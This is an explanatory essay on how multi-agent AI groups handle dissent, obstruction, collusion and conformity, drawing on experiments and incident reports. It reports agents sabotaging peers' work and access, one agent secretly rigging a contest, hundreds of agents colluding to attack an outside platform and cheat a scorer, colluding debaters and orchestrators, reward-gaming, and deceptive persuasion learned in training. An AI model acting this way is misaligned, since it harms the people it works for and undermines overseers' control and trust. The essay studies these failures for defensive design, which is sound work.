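In Anthropic's experiment, three agents each had orders to move the same program into a different language. They had no authority to settle the dispute, and no test could show which language was right, because that depended on what the people who gave the instructions wanted. Over four hours, the agents undid one another's work, cut off one another's access and disguised their own programs to protect them.

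In 98% of the Claude Mythos 5 runs, the agents reached a truce, meaning that all three agreed on a way to resolve the conflict. Agents that made peace often did so after realizing that their peers had conflicting instructions rather than hostile motives. In many of these runs, they apologized, removed their harmful code, explained the conflict in writing and asked for a human to step in.

Agents could also reach a truce without involving anyone, so the 98% is not a rate of escalation. In several Mythos 5 runs, they held a contest to see which language gave the fastest program, and the losers handed the program over to the winner. The agent working in Rust had looked for measures that would seem neutral but favor Rust, and reminded itself not to get caught choosing them. The contest ended the fighting, but two agents had abandoned instructions that their users never withdrew. If one user wanted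 the program in Go because the company's engineers know Go, its speed in Rust was irrelevant.

An agent in this position should ask a person as soon as it sees that the instructions conflict, and before it changes anyone else's access. If the fifth agent in version C of the software review followed this advice and told the others about its second task, the engineer responsible for the database could decide which task came first, probably in a few minutes. The agent becomes an obstructor by hiding the conflict behind a series of excuses.

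### When the group itself is going wrong

Raising a concern within the group may not help if most of its members are doing something they shouldn't. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes a large-scale case. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, sent three researchers to the AI company OpenAI to study how its agents came to attack Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

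In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking skills and meant to keep them isolated from one another. Many were given faulty problems that were impossible to solve, and they began looking for ways to cheat the automatic scorer. About 1,200 agents found a way to communicate through a shared message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack, which seems to have been aimed mainly at learning how the scorer worked.

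METR looked at 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began. More than 90% of them quickly joined in. The agents recognized that the attack was unethical and outside their assigned tasks, but they thought it would help the board's research into cheating and were generally inclined to help their peers. Some also acted as recruiters. They looked for agents with little budget left and urged them to run experiments that could ruin those agents' own tasks, in one case by appealing to an earlier promise.

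At least one agent concluded that another agent's actions were malicious and refused to take part. Its refusal kept it out of the attack but didn't stop the other 700 agents, and METR's main findings don't mention any agent that alerted a person.

The agents objected to one another's plans with words such as HOLD, VETO and STOP, which helped them avoid interfering with each other's work on shared systems. But an agent that opposed the whole project would have needed to reach someone outside the board.

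Peers can also seem to grant permission they have no right to give. METR used AI agents to analyze the transcripts, which were too long for people to read in full. One of these agents suggested that a deceptive act was less worrying than it looked, partly because other agents on the message board had approved it. METR considers its reliance on AI agents for this analysis a limitation, and its counts are estimates.

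*MADBench* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which tested attacks on multi-agent debate, includes a smaller example in which debate led a group to exceed its instructions. A user asked only for a change of address, but an attacker had planted an instruction that led the agents to read an unrelated bill. Two of the five agents at first recommended paying it, while another wrote that the task was still only to update the address. After one round of debate, all five favored payment, and the system sent the money. An agent working alone read the same bill but only changed the address.

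If one member thinks an action falls outside the task, the group can ask the user and should hold off until the user replies, rather than settle the question of permission by discussion. The agents in OpenAI's test also had something simple to report, which was that their tasks looked impossible. Developers can encourage such reports by giving agents a way to make them without going through their peers and by not scoring an accurate report as a failure.

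Published rules for models limit what an agent with concerns may do on its own. Under the 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how the company wants its models to behave, a model should raise its concerns with the people it works for and respect their final decision. It should not take it upon itself to enforce laws or morality, for example by whistleblowing. An agent in the Hugging Face incident could have followed both rules by alerting the staff who ran the test. The fifth reviewer may write to the engineer about its failing test, but it should not contact customers or lock the other four reviewers out of the code.

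### What should the person receive?

An engineer who gets a transcript of twelve rounds of argument may read only the end, when the dissenter may already have given up. *From Debate to Deliberation* (Prakash, 2026) describes a more useful record as part of a method called deliberative collective intelligence. Four agents with different roles first write down their views privately, then challenge and revise the options and score the ones that remain. The discussion ends if one option is far enough ahead, has enough support, or faces no objection serious enough to block it. If the rounds run out first, a fixed series of rules determines the winner.

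Either way, the group produces a record with five parts:

- the chosen option and the reasons for it
- objections that nobody has resolved
- a minority report, which gives the dissenters' positions, their reasons and how confident they are
- the next steps
- conditions under which the group should reopen the decision

The conditions for reopening give a recorded dissent some force. In the software review, the group might agree to reopen the decision if there are fewer customer records after the migration than before. An obstructor would gain little from this, because it could reopen the decision only by showing that the condition had been met.

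Prakash tried the method on 45 tasks. It produced reopening conditions every time and a minority report 98% of the time. The fixed rules had to force a decision in about half the sessions. A language model judge scored the results 8.24 out of 10 on average, compared with 7.75 for an unstructured debate and 8.84 for a single agent. The method used about 62 times as much text as the single agent. It did best on five hidden profile tasks, where it scored 9.56 and the single agent 9.25. On five routine tasks it scored 5.39, compared with the single agent's 7.88.

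These results are a reason to reserve the full procedure for difficult decisions where members know different things. A group might get much of the benefit by writing the same record after an ordinary discussion, but Prakash didn't test that. The results also don't show that the minority reports contained real dissent, because one of the four agents had the job of challenging proposals. Nor do they show that anyone would have acted on the reports. An engineer who receives a minority report with almost every decision will have trouble telling which ones matter, so it would help if each report said how many members still disagree and what they expect to go wrong.

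The group also needs to decide what to do while it waits for an answer. In version A, shipping could destroy records, so the release should wait. In version C, waiting gives the obstructor what it wants. Since the four reviewers may not know which version they are in, they should compare the harm of a day's delay with the harm of a faulty migration. If a delay would be harmful and the team could easily restore any lost records, they can set a deadline and ship if the engineer hasn't replied by then.

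### How likely must hostility be before exclusion pays?

An agent can be right to exclude a peer that is probably honest if keeping it is too dangerous, or to keep one that is probably hostile if it is still useful. *Heterogeneous LLM Debate Under Adversarial Peers* (Nilayam, Ramanna and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to calculate when to exclude a peer.

The researchers ran debates among three copies of a model, then replaced one copy with a different model. The replacement was honest in some debates and instructed in others to commit to a plausible wrong answer and argue for it. They then measured how often the remaining agents' answer changes were to a wrong answer, which they call the harmful-revision rate.

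Let *p*<sub>base</sub> be that rate without the newcomer, *p*<sub>hon</sub> the rate with an honest newcomer and *p*<sub>adv</sub> the rate with a hostile one. If the newcomer is hostile with probability *q*, the expected rate after admitting it is

(1 − *q*)*p*<sub>hon</sub> + *q* *p*<sub>adv</sub>.

Admitting it reduces harm if this is less than *p*<sub>base</sub>, which is the same as

(1 − *q*)(*p*<sub>base</sub> − *p*<sub>hon</sub>) > *q*(*p*<sub>adv</sub> − *p*<sub>base</sub>).

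The difference on the left is the bonus from an honest peer, and the difference on the right is the penalty from a hostile one. The two sides are equal at the break-even probability

*q*<sup>∗</sup> = bonus / (bonus + penalty).

With Llama-3.1-70B on hard math problems, the harmful-revision rate was 89.1% without a newcomer, 35.2% with an honest one and 90.0% with a hostile one. An honest newcomer therefore lowers the rate by 53.9 points, while a hostile one raises it by only 0.9, so the break-even probability of hostility, *q*<sup>∗</sup>, is 0.98. By this measure, the group should admit a peer even if it is 95% likely to be hostile.

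The final answers make that conclusion look reckless. By the end of the debate, the original agents were right 41.8% of the time without a newcomer, 71.1% with an honest one and 21.8% with a hostile one. Nilayam and colleagues don't calculate a break-even probability for accuracy, but applying their formula to these figures gives a bonus of 29.3 points, a penalty of 20.0 points and a *q*<sup>∗</sup> of 0.59. The last column below includes the results of the same calculation for their other two main comparisons.

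| Original agents | Problems | *q*<sup>∗</sup> from harmful revisions | *q*<sup>∗</sup> from final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | Hard math | 0.98 | 0.59 |
| GPT-4.1 | Hard math | 0.88 | 0.96 |
| Llama with 1 billion parameters | Easier math | 0.77 | 0.34 |

The two measures give different results for the larger Llama model because the harmful-revision rate counts only answers that changed. Without a newcomer, the Llama agents changed 12% of their answers at the first opportunity, and nearly all of those changes ended in a wrong answer. A hostile peer could hardly raise that proportion, but it made the agents change their answers in 44% of cases. Harmful changes therefore rose from 11% of all cases to 40%, while the harmful-revision rate barely moved. The rate also covers only the first revision, and the agents' accuracy kept falling for two more rounds.

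For GPT-4.1, a hostile peer lowered final accuracy by only 0.3 points. A difference that small could easily be due to chance, so the 0.96 is uncertain too.

Final accuracy is closer to what users care about, so the lower threshold is the safer guide for Llama. In the earlier example with invented rates, a dissenter that showed three independent signs of obstruction had a 77% chance of being an obstructor. That is high enough for a Llama group to exclude it under the threshold based on final accuracy, but not under the one based on harmful revisions.

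The formula also gives equal weight to losing a correct answer and gaining one. If a loss counted three times as much as a gain, the Llama threshold for accuracy would fall to 29.3 / (29.3 + 3 × 20.0), or 0.33. In the software review, gains probably matter more than losses, since an honest reviewer might save customers' records while an obstructor mostly causes delay. If a gain counted three times as much as a loss, the Llama threshold would rise to 0.81.

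The decision to exclude a peer should depend as much on what it adds as on whether it can be trusted. The newcomers in this experiment ran on a different model, and honest ones corrected many mistakes. A fifth copy of the same model with the same files would have a bonus close to zero, so even a small chance of hostility would justify leaving it out. But if the fifth copy is the only one that has tested the migration, its bonus could be large.

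A group that suspects one of its members can also bring in another agent, which may help even if the group never identifies and removes the unreliable one. Nilayam and colleagues took debates that already contained a hostile copy of Llama-3.1-70B and replaced one of the two honest copies with an honest agent running on another model. Among problems that both honest agents answered correctly at the start, the share on which at least one of them ended up wrong was 30.8% before the replacement and 6.1% after it. Part of the improvement may come from the replacement being better at math, because its own answers counted in the second figure.

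### Delay without persuasion

The hostile peers in Nilayam and colleagues' study pushed wrong answers, but an obstructor like the one in version C only needs to keep the group from deciding. The saboteurs in Berdoz and colleagues' number game rarely achieved more than that.

This is partly because the researchers counted an agreement as valid only if all the honest agents held the same number. A saboteur could therefore prevent a valid agreement by keeping a single honest agent undecided, without winning anyone over to its own number. A group that needs only four out of five members to agree is much harder to stall.

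Delay is also poor evidence of obstruction. Even with no saboteurs, groups using the larger model failed to reach valid agreement in about a third of runs. Larger groups did worse, with success falling from 46.6% for four agents to 33.3% for sixteen across the two models tested. The warning about saboteurs made agreement rarer even when there were none, and it roughly doubled the time that groups using the larger model took to settle. If the four reviewers respond to a slow discussion by telling one another to watch for an obstructor, they may slow it down further.

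The saboteurs followed only one strategy, though, and the results are little evidence of how long a group would hold out if an agreement were urgent.

### Three colluders out of five

Hostile agents can also change a group's answer without persuading its honest members. In Liu and colleagues' tests, five GPT-4o agents answered factual questions, and an orchestrator agent combined their replies into a final answer. When three of the five colluded on a wrong answer, the system gave wrong answers to 28.3% of the questions it had answered correctly without an attack. Yet only 3.26% of the honest agents that started with the right answer switched to a wrong one.

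One question was which film had earned the most worldwide. The two honest agents first answered *Avatar*, which was correct, while the three colluders insisted on *Avengers: Endgame*. After the debate, neither honest agent had adopted the colluders' answer, but both called the evidence unclear. The orchestrator chose *Avengers: Endgame*, citing the majority's agreement.

The colluders therefore succeeded mostly by outnumbering the others. When three hostile agents chose their wrong answers separately, the share of answers they changed fell to 11.3%. Newer models resisted much better. With GPT-6 Astra in every role, three colluders changed only 3.28% of the answers.

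The low rate of conversion is encouraging, but it doesn't hold everywhere. A single hostile peer roughly halved the accuracy of Nilayam and colleagues' Llama agents. Huang and colleagues' lone advocate of a false answer left nearly half of the other agents with that answer after 16 rounds. Liu and colleagues' agents could look up documents about the question, which may have helped them stand firm, and most of the tests had only one round of debate. (Adding one or two more rounds made little difference to the colluders' success.)

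When Liu and colleagues gave the hostile instructions to the orchestrator instead, the attack succeeded every time. An orchestrator can ignore the other agents, so holding firm would not have helped them. A group that lets one agent end discussions and exclude members should worry about that agent at least as much as about a persistent objector.

### Can reputation take the place of exclusion?

A group that keeps a record of its members' past work can reduce the influence of unreliable members without removing them. *MiniRep* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system that does this for multi-agent debate. The paper begins by describing how an agent can cheat ordinary reputation schemes by working honestly until it has earned a high score, then using its influence to push a wrong answer.

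Suppose ten agents have to find the center of a circle. Seven give the right answer, (3, −1), and three hostile agents give (3, 1). If each hostile agent has earned a voting weight of 5 and each honest agent a weight of 2 (invented numbers), the wrong answer wins by 15 to 14.

MiniRep therefore checks each new answer as well as the agent's history. A small language model estimates whether the answer is correct, and another program looks for signs of manipulation. The system limits the combined influence of agents that run on the same model, so nobody can gain power just by starting more copies. If the system flags an answer, it sharply reduces that agent's influence for three tasks, after which the agent can recover.

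Zhang and colleagues tested MiniRep with ten agents, three of them hostile, on 100 tasks of each of three kinds. On hard math problems under attack, MiniRep averaged 62.0% accuracy, compared with 54.4% for the best alternative. Without an attack, the figures were 66.8% and 59.3%. On programming tasks under attack, MiniRep led by only 0.2 points, and on labeling emotions it was better by one measure and worse by another. Against agents that built up a reputation before attacking, it beat the best alternative in five of eight programming tests and tied in two, but its lead was never more than three tasks in a hundred.

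The agents in these tests answered separately instead of debating, and the system combined their answers, so the results don't show what happens when a trusted agent uses its reputation to persuade others. The scheme also depends on agents keeping the same identity between tasks and on a reliable record of which model each one uses.

MiniRep's way of judging quality is a more serious problem for honest dissenters. One of its main inputs is a score for public support, and 85% of that score depends on how well an answer agrees with other agents' answers. MiniRep will therefore tend to underrate a lone agent with the right answer, both on the current task and in its record. The small language model that checks correctness may correct this, but only if it can recognize a good answer that most of the group missed.

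A fairer record would be based on outcomes, such as a count of the customer records after each migration, with separate scores for different kinds of work. Whatever an agent's score, the others should run a test if it takes only five minutes.

### From an answer to an exclusion

These findings support a graded response, in which the group first tries measures that take less effort and are easier to reverse before it considers removing anyone. The table shows one possible order.

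| What the group does | When it goes further |
|---|---|
| Answers the objection and records the answer | The objector gives a reason why the answer fails, or repeats the point without one |
| Asks for a test or a fact that would settle the matter | The test is impossible or too expensive, or its result leaves the dispute open |
| Sets a limit on further discussion | The time runs out with no new evidence |
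| Decides by a quorum and records the dissent | The possible harm is severe, or the group may lack the authority to decide |
| Refers the question to a person | The objector keeps disrupting the work after the person has decided |
| Excludes the objector for a limited time, with a way back | – |

None of these experiments tested the whole sequence, and some steps have better support than others. The case for asking for a test is strongest, because a good test helps whether or not the objector is sincere. In version A, the failing test could end the dispute at the second step. In version B, the dispute should go no further than the fourth step, where the group records the dissent and ships.

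The time limit is the step most likely to silence an honest agent. Limiting repetition is safer than limiting the number of rounds, because it leaves room for a reviewer that is still building its test. But a repetition limit won't stop an obstructor that raises a new topic every time. To handle that, the group can set a budget for checking objections and ask the fifth agent to rank its objections. An honest reviewer would normally rank the fault that could lose records above the column names. If an obstructor ranks a trivial complaint first, it uses up its budget on that complaint. If it ranks the backup schedule first, the group learns something useful.

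A quorum helps the group keep reaching decisions, but it also lets a mistaken majority prevail. Whether a quorum should be enough depends on what the group is deciding. Four out of five reviewers can reasonably choose column names, but they shouldn't be able to override a failing test that nobody has explained when the loss would be permanent. An agent should take that question to the engineer before any vote.

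Some conduct justifies skipping steps. If the fifth agent starts deleting its peers' files, the group should immediately revoke its ability to change files and investigate afterwards, but can still let it send messages. A group can take away an agent's access, its vote and its ability to speak separately, and the danger usually comes from its access. In Anthropic's experiment, agents did harm mainly by interfering with one another's work, and the messages they exchanged helped them make peace.

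Exclusion should also be easy to reverse. In some of the Mythos runs, an agent locked the others out and then restored their access, and the three later reached a truce. MiniRep's cooldown ends automatically, so an honest agent doesn't have to appeal, but it lasts three tasks and would outlast a review that takes only one. An excluded reviewer needs a quick way to appeal to a person while its objection can still affect the release, and its open objections should stay on the list.

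### Who should decide?

Agents in a dispute are badly placed to decide whether to exclude one of them. All the models in Anthropic's experiment mistook their peers' conflicting work for deliberate obstruction. Members of a majority may all make the same mistake, or all take part in misconduct, as they did in the Hugging Face incident. A vote to exclude would have let those agents remove any peer who threatened to report them.

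The group can reasonably handle the early steps itself, such as answering an objection or limiting a discussion, because its members know the code and mistakes at this stage are easy to correct. The group may also suspend an agent's access in an emergency, if doing so automatically alerts a person. A longer exclusion should need that person's approval.

The decision about the release should go to the engineer responsible for the database, who can weigh a delay against the risk to customers, and a decision about exclusion should go to someone who can read the agent's instructions and logs. The same engineer may be able to make both decisions, but not if she gave the fifth agent its second task, because she would then be judging a conflict she had caused.

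Whoever decides should hear from the dissenter directly. Federal judges found with holdout jurors that an account of a dispute that comes mainly from the majority can make disagreement look like misconduct. An orchestrator that summarizes the dispute creates a similar risk, and Liu and colleagues' results show how much damage a compromised orchestrator can do. The fifth agent should therefore be able to send the engineer its own statement and test, and neither the orchestrator nor the other four reviewers should be able to edit or block them.

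## Can an agent be trained to be firm only when it should be?

Even a good procedure for handling objections depends on members who know when to give way. Developers can easily make an agent firmer by telling it to stand its ground, and it will then do better on a test where all its peers are wrong. But an agent can pass that test just as easily by ignoring its peers, so passing doesn't show that it weighs what they say.

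Researchers need two measures to tell these agents apart. *Resistance* is the share of cases in which an agent keeps a correct answer when its peers assert a wrong one. *Receptivity* is the share of cases in which it drops a wrong answer when its peers assert the correct one. An agent that never changes its answer has 100% resistance and 0% receptivity. An agent with calibrated firmness keeps or changes its answer according to the evidence, so it scores high on both measures.

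### Testing agents against right and wrong peers

*Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier* (Hussain and Nielbo, 2026) measured resistance and receptivity in 23 open-weight models. Each model first answered every question alone. The researchers then told it that several other models had all given a different answer. These peers were scripted to agree on a wrong answer if the model had been right, and on the right answer if it had been wrong.

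The questions came from MMLU (multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects), GPQA (hard multiple-choice science questions) and SimpleQA (factual questions without answer options). When four peers were wrong, the models switched to the peers' answer on 22.8% of the MMLU questions they had answered correctly, 54.8% of those from GPQA and 71.0% of those from SimpleQA.

Some of those correct answers were lucky guesses, which a model has little reason to keep. Hussain and Nielbo therefore separately analyzed the answers that models had kept when one peer gave a wrong answer. When four peers gave wrong answers, the models still abandoned 14.7% of these on MMLU and 34.4% on GPQA.

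Models that knew more conformed less on the two multiple-choice collections, but larger models did not. Receptivity was lowest on MMLU, at 59.6%, and highest on SimpleQA, at 94.3%. This is partly reasonable, since an agent that can't check an answer should listen more to others, but it will then also listen to them when they are wrong.

### Why a prompt can't make firmness selective

Hussain and Nielbo next tried five prompts meant to reduce conformity, all of which required an immediate answer. The table shows how four of them changed resistance and receptivity, in percentage points.

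| Prompt | MMLU resistance | MMLU receptivity | GPQA resistance | GPQA receptivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reflection: reconsider before answering | +7.9 | −15.3 | +8.3 | −16.0 |
| Empowered Persona: be confident and independent | +4.5 | −9.5 | +8.0 | −10.8 |
| Anchored Reconsideration: change only for a reason you can name | +4.9 | −10.7 | +4.6 | −11.2 |
| Devil's Advocate: add a dissenter with another wrong answer | +1.5 | −3.7 | −0.7 | −3.7 |

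The fifth prompt, Question Distillation, had a more even tradeoff on MMLU, where resistance rose 5.1 points and receptivity fell 5.8. Plotted against each other, the two measures fell close to a single downward line on each collection across the five prompts and the results with no special prompt (*R*<sup>2</sup> between 0.80 and 0.90, where 1 is a perfect fit). Six data points are not many, but the measures also traded off within almost every model.

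Whether this trade is worthwhile depends on how often the agent is right when it disagrees with its peers. Suppose one side is right in each disagreement, and the agent is right in a share *f* of them. Reflection helps on MMLU only if 7.9*f* is greater than 15.3(1 − *f*), so *f* must be above 66%. In the earlier example of an agent with 80% accuracy facing four peers with 70% accuracy, the agent was right 12% of the time if the peers were independent and 63% if they were copies. Both figures are below 66%, so reflection would do more harm than good in either case, though only slightly more if the peers were copies.

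Hussain and Nielbo's explanation is that a model that must answer at once has only its own answer and its peers' assertion to go on, and right and wrong peers assert their answers in the same way. A prompt can make the model favor its own answer, but the model will then do so whether its peers are right or wrong. Hussain and Nielbo designed Anchored Reconsideration to avoid this by asking the model to decide on the merits, but it too made the model resist right peers as well as wrong ones. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025) likewise found that telling debating agents to value correctness over agreement did not reduce the number of correct answers they abandoned.

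The Devil's Advocate prompt failed in a different way, lowering resistance in 14 of the 23 models on MMLU, and its small average gain could be due to chance. A dissenter with the correct answer did much better, reducing conformity from 22.8% to 15.3% on MMLU and from 71.0% to 54.9% on SimpleQA. Human devil's advocates also tend to help less than sincere dissenters, but Asch's participants benefited even from a dissenter who was wrong. To help the models, a dissenter apparently had to give the correct answer as well as break the majority's unanimity.

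### When reasoning improves both measures

In another condition, models saw the same peer answers but reasoned step by step before answering. Across all of MMLU, this raised resistance by 2.6 points and receptivity by 2.2, and either gain could be due to chance. But in the 20 subjects where a model can work out the answer, such as mathematics and physics, reasoning raised resistance by 7.2 points and receptivity by 9.6. In the 37 subjects that mostly require recall, it made little difference to either.

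A correct derivation gives the model evidence independent of its peers, which can support them when they are right and contradict them when they are wrong. But the model has to be able to complete the derivation. On GPQA, where the models averaged only 36.9% alone, reasoning acted much like another prompt, raising resistance by 4.7 points and lowering receptivity by 10.0.

Hussain and Nielbo divided the subjects after seeing that reasoning helped on MMLU but not on the other two collections, which makes the result less secure. But a person who knew only their written rule agreed with them on 56 of the 57 subjects.

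The benefit seems to conflict with Mansuri and colleagues' finding that switching reasoning off helped groups. The tasks may explain the difference. A mathematics question contains everything needed to solve it, but an agent in a hidden-profile group starts with misleading facts, and reasoning carefully from them can make that agent more confident in the wrong option.

Hussain and Nielbo expect that looking up a document or running a tool would improve both measures on more kinds of question, though they didn't test this. In version A of the software review, the fifth agent can rerun the failing test after each proposed fix, so it doesn't need to settle how stubborn to be in general.

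### Persuasion-Balanced Training

Training changes the model itself, so it might succeed where prompts don't. *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion* (Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal, 2024) introduced an early method, Persuasion-Balanced Training. It trains a model on pairs of replies, one better than the other. The better reply holds firm in some pairs and gives way in others.

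The pairs come from two small models discussing a trivia question. The models first answer separately, because otherwise the second tends to copy the first. They then take turns as persuader and listener, and the program generates several replies at each turn. A persuader may appeal to logic, emotion or its own credibility, and a listener may be told to accept or to resist. Each reply starts a new branch of the conversation, and a branch ends when the models agree or after four turns.

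The program then scores every reply. If *y* is a reply, its score is

*s*(*y*) = correct(*y*) + the sum of *s*(*y*′) over all direct responses *y*′,

where correct(*y*) is 1 if the reply gives the right answer and 0 otherwise. A reply therefore earns credit both for being right and for leading to right answers later.

One of the questions asks when Rolls-Royce acquired Bentley. An agent correctly answers 1931, but its peer insists on 1998. Suppose the agent holds firm in one branch, and two of the peer's possible responses then accept 1931. Holding firm scores 3. If the agent concedes in another branch, the conversation ends on a wrong answer and conceding scores 0. Holding firm is therefore the better reply in this pair. If the agent had started with 1998 and its peer with 1931, conceding would normally be the better reply.

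Stengel-Eskin and colleagues first trained models to imitate the better replies. They then used direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes the better reply in each pair more likely relative to the worse one. The data had more examples of resistance than acceptance, so they discarded some resistance examples to balance the two. For comparison, they trained other copies only to accept or only to resist. Each cell in the table shows resistance, then receptivity, in percent.

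| Training | Mistral-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.3 / 65.6 | 27.1 / 59.2 | 54.5 / 61.5 |
| Accept only | 20.9 / 62.6 | 27.6 / 57.4 | 41.7 / 66.2 |
| Resist only | 64.7 / 22.4 | 54.7 / 19.4 | 50.7 / 13.7 |
| Balanced | 53.0 / 59.2 | 61.7 / 60.2 | 80.4 / 68.7 |

Training models only to resist made them reject most corrections. It didn't even make the largest model more resistant on average, probably because some training runs taught it to refuse to answer. Balanced training raised both resistance and receptivity for the two Llama models, though the smaller one gained only a point of receptivity. Mistral gained 28 points of resistance and lost about 6 of receptivity, still a far better tradeoff than any of Hussain and Nielbo's prompts produced.

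Balanced training apparently taught the smaller Llama model to compare its current answer with its peer's and choose the one it found more plausible. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues could predict about 96% of the trained model's decisions to switch or stay from the probabilities it assigned to the two answers. Training didn't need to supply new evidence, because the model already had the knowledge to make this comparison but often hadn't used it.

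This also suggests that the method will fail when the truth is implausible. In version A, four reviewers with this training might find it far more plausible that a familiar script is safe than that it loses a record when a customer is editing. They would then reject a correct warning unless they ran the test.

The training improved the models' performance in teams. When the large and small Llama models worked as a pair, their final accuracy depended heavily on which model spoke first. Balanced training for the large model raised their average accuracy from 71.7% to about 74% and made the order matter much less.

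### Large gains on safety, small gains on knowledge

*Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* (Tan, Chin and colleagues, 2025) extended this approach to professional knowledge and to safety, where the correct option is the safe one. After a model answered, a scripted speaker tried up to three times to change its mind, using evidence, expert opinion, emotion or repetition. In the training data, the better reply refuted a misleading appeal or accepted a correct one. The table gives Llama-3.1-8B's resistance and receptivity, in percent, after three appeals.

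| Method | Knowledge questions | Safety questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.4 / 98.7 | 5.8 / 71.7 |
| Prompt urging caution | 5.2 / 98.6 | 19.0 / 87.3 |
| Training to resist only | 93.4 / 14.4 | 99.3 / 1.2 |
| Balanced training | 26.5 / 89.4 | 86.0 / 70.3 |

On safety questions, balanced training greatly improved resistance while barely reducing receptivity. On knowledge questions, the model still abandoned nearly three quarters of its correct answers after this training. The model's accuracy before any persuasion may explain the difference. On safety questions, training raised this accuracy from 72% to 89%, so the model had learned more about which answers were safe and could check the speaker's claims against that knowledge. On knowledge questions, accuracy stayed at about 37%.

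The cautious prompt is an exception to Hussain and Nielbo's line because it raised both measures on safety questions. It had almost no effect on knowledge questions. These results come from only one model, which may have been able to identify an unsafe answer when prompted to check for one.

### Learning among peers

Developers can also use reinforcement learning, in which a model tries answers and a program rewards the good ones. In *LLMs Can't Handle Peer Pressure*, Song, Pala and colleagues (2025) trained models this way on simulated quizzes with peers who supported or opposed the models' answers. Rewarding correct final answers worked best overall of the methods they tried, but it also made the models' accuracy depend more on what peers said than before training.

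Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Context Learning*, suggest why. They gave a small model two peers, one always right and the other always wrong, and a record of five earlier rounds that it could use to tell them apart. Rewarding correct answers raised its accuracy on math problems from 56.7% to 86.5% when it could read the peers' reasoning. But when both peers were wrong, its accuracy fell to 48.7%, below the 64.9% that a copy trained without peers scored alone. If the model saw only the peers' answers, its accuracy fell from 73.0% to 5.4% when both were wrong.

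The model hadn't learned to trust the reliable peer either. When the researchers swapped the peers' roles at test time, so that the one with the good record was wrong, accuracy fell only from 86.5% to 81.1%. In training, one of the two answers had always been right, so the model could do well by choosing between them and had little reason to solve the problem itself. (The percentages are consistent with a test of only 37 problems, but the same collapse occurred with a second model and on programming tasks.)

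Zhou and colleagues therefore split the task into two stages. The model first sees only the record of earlier rounds and uses it to describe its peers and name the most reliable one. It then sees the current question, the current answers and its own description, but not the record. Rewarding the model for naming the right peer as well as for answering correctly raised accuracy on the math problems to 100%. Without the two stages, the extra reward lowered accuracy from 86.5% to 75.7%, because the model guessed who was reliable from the current answers instead of the record.

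In a harder test, three peers deliberately gave plausible wrong answers and one gave right ones. With peers' reasoning visible, a Qwen model scored 90.0% on general questions after the two-stage training, compared with 78.9% for a version trained without the record. These results don't separate resistance to wrong answers from receptivity to right ones. They also depend on one peer always being right. When the peer with the best record erred, one large model's accuracy dropped by more than 40%.

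This comes closest to training an agent to recognize bad faith, but as with Feng and Pan's detector, the agent learns who has been wrong, not why. None of these results on factual questions shows an agent learning to judge motive.

### What should a reward pay for?

An agent rewarded for correct final answers can reach them by copying a peer, as Zhou and colleagues' model did, or by ignoring the discussion. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) encountered the second problem in *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*. When they rewarded debating agents for answering correctly and stating their confidence accurately, the agents stopped responding to one another and wrote only their final answers.

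The researchers responded by also rewarding phrases such as "I agree" and "but I think", with half the weight they gave a correct answer. This got the agents to mention their peers again, but an agent can write "I agree" without having considered anything.

The confidence reward is better designed. If an agent's answer has a probability *p* of being right and the agent states a confidence of *w*, its expected reward is proportional to

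*p* log *w* + (1 − *p*) log(1 − *w*).

This is highest when *w* equals *p*. An agent that is right 70% of the time expects about −0.61 if it states 70% and −0.93 if it states 95%, so overstating its confidence lowers its expected score. But an agent could get the maximum by giving an answer it knows is wrong and stating zero confidence in it, so the reward for correctness has to be large enough to prevent this.

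With this training, agents corrected more of their wrong answers and kept more of their right ones than in ordinary debate, but their accuracy was only slightly higher than that of a majority vote without discussion. On grade-school math problems, a Qwen model scored 91.0% with the training, 84.7% with ordinary debate, and 90.8% with a majority vote.

The scoring in Persuasion-Balanced Training can also favor a stubborn reply over a correct one. If a mistaken agent accepts the right answer, the conversation ends and its reply scores 1. If it refuses, its reply scores 0, but the peer may then restate the right answer in three alternative responses, and adding their scores brings the refusal's score to 3. The balanced models still improved, so this can't have dominated the data, but averaging the later scores instead of adding them would reduce the problem.

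A developer could instead reward changes for the better. *Beyond Solo and Consistency* (2026) does this to train a program that decides which messages agents should receive. The program earns 2 points when an agent changes from wrong to right, loses 2 when an agent changes from right to wrong, and earns 1 for blocking a message to an agent that is already right. This makes sense for a program that only passes messages. If the agents themselves earned 2 points for a correction and 1 for staying right, they could score higher by making a mistake on purpose and then fixing it.

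A simple way to remove that incentive is to reward the agent for changes in its correctness. Let *z*<sub>*t*</sub> be 1 if the agent is right in round *t* and 0 if it is wrong. The agent receives *z*<sub>1</sub> for its first answer and *z*<sub>*t*</sub> − *z*<sub>*t*−1</sub> for each later round, so a deliberate mistake loses as much as its correction gains. But over *T* rounds the rewards add up to *z*<sub>*T*</sub>, so the agent is again rewarded only for its final answer. Another option is to train separate critics to revise answers that other agents wrote, as *MADA-RL* (2026) does. These critics can't plant errors in the first answers because they don't write them.

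Rewarding justified changes requires judging the agent's reasons as well as its answers. An agent could learn to cite a peer's evidence after deciding to switch for some other reason. To check this, developers could remove the evidence and see whether the agent still switches. If the fifth reviewer drops its objection because of a proposed fix, it should keep the objection in a copy of the discussion where nobody proposed a fix.

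Training should not reward a dissenter just for winning people over. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) describes a model that was rewarded according to how far it moved a listener's belief. The model was supposed to choose from a fixed set of evidence, but as training went on, it increasingly used false information, misrepresented the evidence and pressured the listener, especially when the listener was hard to persuade.

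A group would benefit more if agents disclosed evidence against their own positions, but none of the training methods above directly rewards this. In Mansuri and colleagues' hiring panels, reasoning models tended to share only notes that supported their choice. A reward for each contrary fact would encourage agents to list trivial ones, such as an awkward column name in a release they want to ship. It would be better to show the disclosed facts to a separate agent and base the reward on how much they improve that agent's decision. Even then, an agent might hold back the decisive fact if it expected a larger reward for disclosing it later, so the reward should fall with each round of delay.

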